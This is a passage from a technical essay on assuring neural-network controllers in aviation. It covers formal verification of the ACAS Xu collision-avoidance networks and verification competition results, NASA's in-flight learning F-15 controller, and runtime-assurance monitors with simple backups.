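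Two other papers try to estimate the norm itself, though both still assume that the kernel is right. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a value makes the algorithm overcautious, while too low a value may make it unsafe. Its algorithm estimates the norm from the data as they arrive. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* goes further and proves a safety guarantee for the whole tuning procedure, using a deliberate overestimate of the norm.

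*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that makes no assumptions about the function and keeps the proportion of unsafe trials below a level the user chooses, though that level cannot be zero. This may suit a laboratory robot that survives an occasional fall, but it is much harder to accept for a brain stimulator.

No algorithm can remove the need for assumptions, because a function about which nothing is known could drop to any depth between two tested settings, and no amount of data would rule that out. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no control policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about the unknown system, and it assumes a known bound on the norm. An assessor who receives a safety proof based on such a bound must therefore check that the bound comes from knowledge of the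 machine.

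## Aircraft collision avoidance networks and the reach of formal proof

Proofs about the learned function alone do not require this assumption. A standard test case for these proofs is a set of 45 small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The networks were developed from the compression network that Leofante and colleagues listed among their exceptions in 2018.

### The table and the networks

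Large airliners must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision. Engineers have since developed a newer family of systems, ACAS X. To build it, they model mathematically how aircraft move, how uncertain the sensors are, and how bad a collision or a needless alert would be. An optimisation algorithm then computes the best advisory for each situation. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns. Its developers stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports concern about how much memory certified avionics hardware would need to hold the table.

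Each of the 45 networks has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It uses a different network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and all 45 together take up less than three megabytes.

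Engineers can check a table's entries one by one because there are a finite number of them, but a network also gives an answer for every situation between those entries. Developers had tested the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, though Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot show that a network has no faulty outputs.

The networks remained a research prototype. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2020, specifies lookup tables. A simpler explanation than missing assurance is that the table already worked, and a manufacturer can solve a memory problem by fitting more memory. The choice of tables also fits the view that missing assurance keeps networks out of safety-critical roles.

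### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Like the 2010 method, Reluplex looks for an input that violates the specification and proves the property if none exists. The ReLU units make this search difficult. Each unit is either on (its output equals its input) or off (its output is zero). If every unit's state is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, can search it efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

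Reluplex therefore postpones the choice between on and off for as long as it can. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The program starts with every variable at 0. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5, and the first unit's output has to rise to 0.5 with it. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the program raises the input to 0.5 too. Then x must also be 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct. The program has found a solution, x = 0.5, without treating on and off as separate cases.

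When the program has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases and checks each case separately. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the rest.

They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best of the others answered three. They then tested ten properties that matter for collision avoidance, including these:

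| Situation and required behaviour | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
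| Nearby intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. If they are right, the specification was wrong. Discovering this is useful, but an assessor would want someone other than the developer to decide whether a failed property still matters.

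### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

Checking a proposed violation is easy, since one only has to run the network. The search is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, the task is to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every clause, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", is true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

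ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. Real inputs can also take values such as 0.4, but the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it detects them. A network can add up the clause units in one output and these detectors in another. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

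The theorem is about the worst case, and the networks engineers want to verify may be much easier. Even networks deliberately built as puzzles can be solved. Edoardo Manino built a hundred networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables each, to test verifiers on questions with known answers. In 2025 three verifiers solved all of them.

### Bounds made of straight lines

Today's leading verifiers start from an approximation, as Pulina and Tacchella did in 2010, but they bound each unit's output with sloping lines instead of constants. The best known is alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois.

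The earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, shows the advantage. Interval arithmetic could not prove its true range, 0 to 1, however finely it divided x. Here ReLU(x) simply equals x, so only the second unit needs approximating. Its input z = x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Over that range the line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z), and the line αz is never above it, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines gives

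x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 1)

The left side is never below 0. With α = 1 the right side is exactly 1, so a single calculation proves the true range. With α = 0 the upper bound would be 2, so the tightness of the bound depends on the slope. Alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, a method of repeated small improvements, which is where the "alpha" in its name comes from.

In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. It replaces each unit with its upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, to get a bound in terms of the previous layer. The verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain, then evaluates the resulting linear function at its worst point. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

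Lines are not always enough. Take

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), with x between −2 and 2

The graph is a triangular bump that peaks at y = 1 when x = 0. The best upper bound these lines give is 2, so they cannot prove a specification such as y ≤ 1.5. The verifier then branches on the middle unit. When that unit is on, x is at least 0 and the bound becomes 1 − x/2. When it is off, x is at most 0 and the bound becomes 1 + x/2. Both bounds are at most 1, which proves the specification.

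In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier sets aside every case whose bound already meets the specification and splits the others again. In a deep network, each case also has a condition on some intermediate value, for example that v ≥ 0. The verifier can include this condition by adding βv to the upper bound, where β is zero or positive. Where the condition holds, the added term cannot lower the bound, so the bound stays valid. Where v is negative, the term can lower the bound, and the verifier searches for the β that gives the tightest result overall. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

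### The 2025 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The 2025 edition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), had seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. The teams chose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public, and the organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. The 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track.

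A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 points for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it gave no answer. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. For most instances, nobody knew the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply the offending input, and the organisers ran the network on it to check the violation.

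That check was harder than expected because the same input sometimes gave slightly different outputs on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings for the regular track. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification exactly on the organisers' machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Solved, exact check | Score, exact check | Wrong, exact check | Score, with tolerance | Wrong, with tolerance |
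|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

SobolBox's errors are less alarming than they look, because it samples inputs instead of bounding the output, and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound.

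The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved about 95% of the regular track's 2,699 instances, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. This share is weak evidence of how verifiers would do on an arbitrary network, because researchers proposed benchmarks that they expected to be informative within the time limits, and 1,080 of the instances concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. All 124 instances that alpha-beta-CROWN left unsolved involved image classifiers.

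The ACAS Xu networks have become an easy test. The benchmark applies four of the 2017 properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2025, three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, including the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

The largest network in the extended track was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, in which the allowed changes to the image ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. But size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since the same tool solved only 125 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers, which language models also use, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products badly.

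Another extended benchmark tested classifiers of road signs, with each pixel allowed to change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels. Alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample in 43 of the 45 instances and proved none. The verifier worked well here, but the networks were not robust to these changes.

### The 2026 edition

In 2026 the competition grew to thirteen tools and 3,373 regular-track instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances, about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and made no errors in the regular track. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If an AI agent can help a small team build a verifier this good so quickly, a shortage of tools is unlikely to remain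 the main obstacle to proving properties of small networks.

The organisers also entered a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds without branching. It solved 46% of the instances, which therefore require few of the techniques described above.

As harder test cases, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be provably robust. The classifier with the highest proved share got 84% of its test images right. For 66% of the images, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the highest proved share was 35%. On this evidence, proofs about image classifiers still leave a large share of ordinary pictures without any guarantee, even when the networks are trained for provability.

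The 2026 edition also used a more expressive specification language, which can relate several runs of one network or several different networks. One new ACAS Xu benchmark concerns monotonicity, the property that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Four of the five participating tools found a violation in all 50 instances, though this does not show whether the violations would matter in flight.

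### From safe advisories to a safe flight

Each of these results covers a single evaluation of a network, but an aircraft consults its collision avoidance system repeatedly, and each turn changes the situation for the next advisory. Suppose the network alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second. Each advisory might be acceptable on its own, but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would keep flying towards the intruder. The proof that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead does not rule this out.

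An aircraft and its controller together form a closed loop. To verify it, engineers need a model of how the aircraft moves, and they must track whole sets of positions and headings through many decisions. Each step adds approximation error, which carries into the next. Sasaki et al. describe an annual contest for closed-loop verification, which complements the competition on single networks. Four tools took part in 2026.

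In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier situations could lead to them. Where this failed to prove safety, they made the cells smaller. They eventually found encounters in which the original ACAS Xu networks, run without the cell approximation, steered the aircraft into a collision.

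Their assumptions favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight. A system that can fail under these conditions cannot be assumed safe under worse ones. The same 45 networks had by then passed most of the checks on single outputs, so those checks were too weak to establish safety. This is stronger evidence about why assurance is missing than the 2017 results, because researchers now had good methods of proof, and the networks failed when they applied such methods to the property that matters most.

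It may also be impossible to guarantee that no collision will ever happen, since an intruder might turn suddenly into the drone's path. Safety standards instead require a sufficiently low rate of failure. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Sydney Katz, Kyle Julian and colleagues calculated upper limits on the probability of a collision. They used a verifier to find every advisory that a network could give in each small region of situations. They then combined the results with a model in which aircraft move partly at random, always assuming the worst of the possible advisories. The limits were meaningful for networks loosely inspired by ACAS X. Such a limit is closer to what an assessor needs, but it depends on how well the random model describes real pilots, winds and sensors, which has to be established from flight data.

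### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model the network using exact real arithmetic, but computers round. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 10⁸ leaves it unchanged. In that format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and different processors add a layer's terms in different orders. This can explain why a counterexample fails on another machine.

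The verifier also rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but the proof must also cover the processor aboard the aircraft.

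Proving a property with a safety margin can protect it against rounding errors. Suppose a verifier proves that the right advisory beats every other by at least 0.01 points, and a separate analysis shows that rounding on the aircraft's hardware can change no score by more than 0.001. Then rounding cannot change the advisory. A property that holds only narrowly could still fail because of rounding.

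The competition's organisers tightened the rules in 2026. A counterexample can now refute another tool's proof only if its input meets the specification exactly and its output, computed in a fixed software environment, violates it exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that produced the counterexample still earns its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible without settling which answer is right.

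### Bugs and checkable proofs

A verifier is a complicated program and may contain mistakes. If it reports a violation, anyone can check the report by running the network on the offending input. A false report that a property holds is more dangerous and harder to detect, because there is usually nothing comparable to check.

Verifiers have reported false proofs of safety in competitions. For 2025, the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of 50 instances, each with a hidden counterexample that common search methods tend to miss. CORA reported 18 of these as proved safe and NeuralSAT 12. Both tools earned points for these answers under the exact scoring and were penalised only under the tolerant scoring. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN made its only regular-track error on a later version of its own team's benchmark.

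Other cases remain open. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may use a better method for this architecture, or it may have a bug. It gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the regular track. The benchmark is badly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers had removed the instances with easily found counterexamples. ACT received full marks under the rules because nobody produced a counterexample.

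A verifier can avoid such doubts if it outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check. For branch and bound, the proof is a record of the splits and a short calculation for each final case. In the triangular example, the case with the middle unit on requires x ≥ 0 and gives y ≤ 1 − x/2. Violating the specification requires y > 1.5. Adding the two conditions on y gives x < −1, which contradicts x ≥ 0. The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each line is a valid bound on its unit, and that each final case ends in such a contradiction. It doesn't have to repeat the search that found the proof, so it has time to use exact fractions.

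Omri Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to a successor of Reluplex in 2022. The competition's organisers named mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026, but tools can still win without them. Proofs are attractive for aviation because an assessor could examine a small checker thoroughly and would not need to trust the verifier.

### Translating requirements into network inputs

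A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement, and someone has to write that statement in terms the verifier accepts. Engineers think in metres and degrees, but networks usually receive rescaled numbers. If the training data had an average distance of 20,000 metres and a range of 40,000, the network would receive a distance of 10,000 metres as (10,000 − 20,000)/40,000 = −0.25. An engineer who used the wrong average in the specification would get a valid proof about the wrong range of distances. Angles also need care, because headings of 179 and −179 degrees are only two degrees apart but lie at opposite ends of the input scale. A region that includes both has to be written as two separate ranges.

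Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's older specification language could not express requirements involving linear relations between quantities, such as one that applies whenever the drone flies at least twice as fast as the intruder. Engineers had to replace such a rule with fixed ranges for each speed, which cover a different set of encounters. The new version removes this limit.

Researchers have also changed networks to suit the verifiers. A database index in one benchmark originally used a tree of networks, with the first one's output selecting the next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switching, so the designers trained a single larger network, and any proof applies to that replacement. ACAS Xu also switches between networks, using the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation to select one of 45. When the time falls between two of the nine values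 used for selection, ordinary code has to choose the network, and proofs about the individual networks do not cover that choice.

ACAS Xu is still a favourable case for formal proof because its five inputs all have a clear physical meaning, so engineers can write "intruder directly ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody can yet define "runway ahead" as a range of pixel values for a network that takes camera images.

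## Flight controllers that learn in the air, and the monitors around them

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks stay valid because the networks' weights are fixed after training. A flight controller that learns in the air changes its own weights, so a proof that held at takeoff may not hold later in the flight. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew such controllers on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s.

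Engineers design a conventional flight controller around a model of the intact aircraft. If a control surface jams or breaks off, that model is wrong. NASA wanted a network to learn the damaged aircraft's behaviour quickly enough for the pilot to land.

### From fixed weights to learning in flight

The project began with a network that did not learn in flight. According to NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), engineers trained it on wind-tunnel data to estimate how the aircraft would respond to its controls at each speed and altitude. A separate control algorithm used these estimates. The weights stayed fixed during the 15 flights of spring 1999.

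The next version, Generation I, added a second network that learned in flight, recording how the aircraft's measured behaviour differed from the first network's estimates. The second network was a dynamic cell structure, as in Charles Jorgensen's 1997 work, which Leofante and colleagues listed among their exceptions.

Generation II gave the learning network more direct control. When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft should respond. A simplified model of the F-15 then works out the control-surface movements that would produce this response, and a conventional feedback loop corrects the remaining error. The network adds a correction to the resulting commands. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three small networks, with seven weights for pitch,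 six for roll and ten for yaw. Each output is a weighted sum of inputs such as the pilot's command, the tracking error and the angle of attack.

Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changes each weight w by

Δw = −G (e·b + L·|e|·w) × 0.0125

Here b is the input that the weight multiplies, e is the error signal, and G and L are constants the engineers choose. The first term in the brackets moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second pulls the weight back towards zero. If b never exceeds some size B, the second term is larger whenever w exceeds B/L, so the weight cannot grow without limit.

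The engineers also capped the weights and added a dead zone so that the networks ignored small errors. They set the zone's width at 120% of the errors they had seen in simulations of moderately aggressive manoeuvres by an undamaged aircraft.

Such a network is difficult to assure only because it learns. With its weights frozen, it is linear and far simpler than the ACAS Xu networks, and control engineers have had good methods for linear systems for decades.

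### Two simulated failures

The first failure affected the stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that provide most of the F-15's pitch and roll control. Software held the left stabilator still, so pulling the stick back produced half the usual pitching force, and the aircraft rolled more than it pitched. Two test pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10.

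Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from the network. The pilots generally found the pitch response better, but one had a roll oscillation, in which his corrections fell out of step with the aircraft and kept it rocking. He rated roll control 7 in two of the three failure settings. A pitch weight caused the oscillation by feeding roll commands into pitch. In a computer model, a larger roll weight would have fixed the problem, but that weight had not grown because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. A narrower dead zone would have let the network respond, but could have made it too sensitive at other times.

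The pilots were learning too. When one of them first flew the failure without the network, he rated it 6 for approaching the other aircraft and 5 for holding position. When he flew it again on a later day, he rated both tasks 3. With two pilots and such large practice effects, these ratings are weak evidence about whether the network helped.

The second failure made the aircraft less stable. The modified F-15 had small extra wings, called canards, ahead of its main wings, and software moved the canards as the angle of attack changed. The team could bring the aircraft close to instability by changing a multiplier in that software. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured two safety margins. One, converted here from decibels, is how far the control loop's strength could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The other, phase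 margin, is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of a cycle.

| Canard multiplier | Tolerable loss of strength, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

This is much better evidence for the network than the pilots' ratings are, because the benefit is large and grows with the severity of the failure. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, a later NASA paper by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about these flights. It reports potential gains after destabilising damage, little or no gain after control surface failures, and a tendency to oscillate.

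### The limits that protected the pilot

The F-15's conventional flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single processor. The worst likely fault was therefore a runaway command that drove a control surface hard in one direction and kept it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain how the flight computers guarded against this in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*.

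Their first monitor switched back to the conventional controller if the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles, rotation rates or accelerations. It also let the network operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. In simulation, a runaway pitch command tripped this monitor at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A runaway roll command never tripped the monitor, although the aircraft's response was unacceptable.

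The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It placed a moving window around the command, which could change at any speed inside the window, but the window itself drifted slowly. If the command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge, where the limiter slowed it and paused the learning. If this continued for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disengaged the network. The same runaway pitch command now produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

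To test the limiter, the team simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a runaway command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the predicted load on any part of the airframe exceeded 80% of its design limit, they flew that condition only if further runs with recorded pilot inputs predicted a lower load.

The limiter had two drawbacks. The pilot could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted. And in some simulations of the largest failures, the limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as the network started, so the aircraft would have lost the network's help when it needed it most.

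Reverting to the conventional controller also worked only because that controller could still fly the aircraft. The team had tested each level of instability without the network before switching the network on. NASA wanted the network for cases of real damage, when the conventional controller might be unable to cope. So although engineers could test a learning controller safely, the flights don't show that anyone could depend on one.

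### Why continued learning weakens the evidence

For example, in Bosworth's flights, after one series of manoeuvres with the multiplier at −1.5, the pilot repeated the last one, a sweep of faster and faster stick movements, without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the control loop grew stronger, which reduced a different safety margin at high frequencies and might eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule did not measure stability margin, so it could not balance better tracking against this danger. The margins in the table are for weights frozen at their average during a single sweep, so they would be different after more flying.

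Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe the certification problem similarly in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. Under DO-178B, the forerunner of DO-178C, software in service must behave as it did in testing. They note that learning software is still deterministic, because the same inputs and starting weights always give the same result. But the starting weights may differ each time the pilot engages the system, and the inputs depend on the flight. Developers therefore have to show that learning settles on good weights within seconds and remains stable on the way.

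Learning can go wrong when control is good, because the commands hardly change and the algorithm receives mostly sensor noise, which it may start to fit. Engineers can stop the learning or add deliberate disturbances to keep the data informative, but Jacklin and colleagues say such fixes are very hard to verify.

Testing every permitted set of weights would not prove the controller safe, because an aircraft can be stable with each set held fixed and still become unstable while the weights are changing. It would also be a large task, since 23 weights, each between two limits, have 2²³, or about 8.4 million, extreme combinations alone. The designers proved that the errors and weights would stay bounded using Lyapunov's method, which tracks a quantity like energy and shows that it cannot keep growing. But Jacklin and colleagues point out that the theory gives neither the size of the final error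 nor the time needed to reach it, and a pilot needs to know both.

### What the guidance of the 2000s proposed

NASA's first guidance was strongest on networks that don't learn in flight. In *Verification & Validation of Neural Networks for Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002) told engineers to check the training data, the acceptable range of each output, and the network's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs. They also told engineers to look for unexpected jumps between the wind-tunnel data points and to confirm that loading the weights into the aircraft had not changed them. For networks that learn in flight, they added a check on adaptation time but said their coverage was not comprehensive.

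Later work tried to fill the gap. *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (2007), a supplement to a general software verification standard, drew on more than five years of research for NASA and covered adaptive systems. Jacklin and colleagues proposed combining mathematical analysis with simulations that search for unstable conditions. They also described a "Confidence Tool" that estimates the uncertainty of a network's output during flight and can stop the learning when that uncertainty grows too large. The tool cannot determine whether the learning has produced the best weights or only mediocre ones.

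Jacklin and colleagues also asked when a learning system is worth having. Engineers often prepare several sets of controller settings in advance and let the computer choose among them based on speed and altitude. This gives up some adaptability but avoids many of the problems of a learning system. Where preset settings work, engineers have little reason to use a learning controller.

### A simple backup and a switch

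The F-15's limiter belongs to a family of designs that avoid verifying the learned controller. The best known, the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller for normal operation, a simple backup that engineers can verify, and a runtime monitor that switches to the backup while the backup can still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor must check whether the machine can stay safe as well as whether it is safe now, because a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet crashed but no controller can prevent the collision.

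In one version, before the monitor passes on a command, it predicts where the command will take the machine and simulates the backup from there. It allows the command only if the backup would avoid every hazard and reach a state it can maintain, such as a standstill. Otherwise it starts the backup immediately. The safety argument is an induction. If the backup can recover now, the monitor either allows a command after which the backup can still recover, or starts a recovery it has already checked. This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds however much they change.

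Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor must therefore intervene while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must act at the first check where the obstacle is less than 52 metres away.

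The calculation depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 90 metres to stop. If the monitor still intervenes at 50 metres, the car has 40 metres left after the reaction time and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40), or about 14 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed.

Aircraft already use the same idea to protect human pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares an F-16's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it.

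The standards body ASTM International made the design a standard practice, F3269. It published the first version in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft in general. Under F3269, developers may use a complex function that they cannot assure by conventional means, provided that a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions bound its behaviour. Those parts must be assured by conventional means.

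### Learned controllers on the X-62A

More capable learned controllers have flown since the F-15 project. In December 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency, began flying AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The agents had learned by trial and error in simulation. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA reported 21 test flights by then, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

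Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agents off, though DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft was also built to test experimental controllers and return control to the pilot if a controller exceeds set limits. In 2025 Saab and the defence company Helsing flew an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter, again with a pilot aboard. These flights show that learned functions can do demanding and dangerous flying without a proof that they are safe, provided somebody can take over. A few dozen flights are too few to show that the accident rate would be low if nobody could.

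Civil aviation is further behind. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which the US transport department's library published in June, reports on three years of research that included runtime monitors, yet still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. If the report is right, F3269 has not by itself given developers a clear route to approval.

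### What the monitor leaves unsolved

With a monitor in place, engineers have to prove that the monitor and the backup are safe, instead of the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this is much easier. The monitor only has to recognise danger in time, not fly well, and its proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof each time they change the main controller, which matters for a project that changes its software as often as the X-62A project did. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) go further in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, calling it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify every part of an autonomous machine.

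The main controller's quality still matters, even with the lighter burden. If it makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor and backup prevent 98% of the resulting accidents, there will be one accident in five million hours. That rate is 200 times the limit of one in a billion hours for catastrophic aircraft failures. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller it guards.

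The backup also needs a safe state to put the vehicle in. A car can usually stop, and an aeroplane can circle at a safe height, but neither option helps an aeroplane just above the runway. The F-16 system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Preventing a crash may not be enough. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

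A cautious monitor reduces performance. A car monitor that always allowed for a wet road would brake at 90 metres on a dry one, two seconds earlier than necessary. People may respond by disabling the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the F-16's protection. The system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

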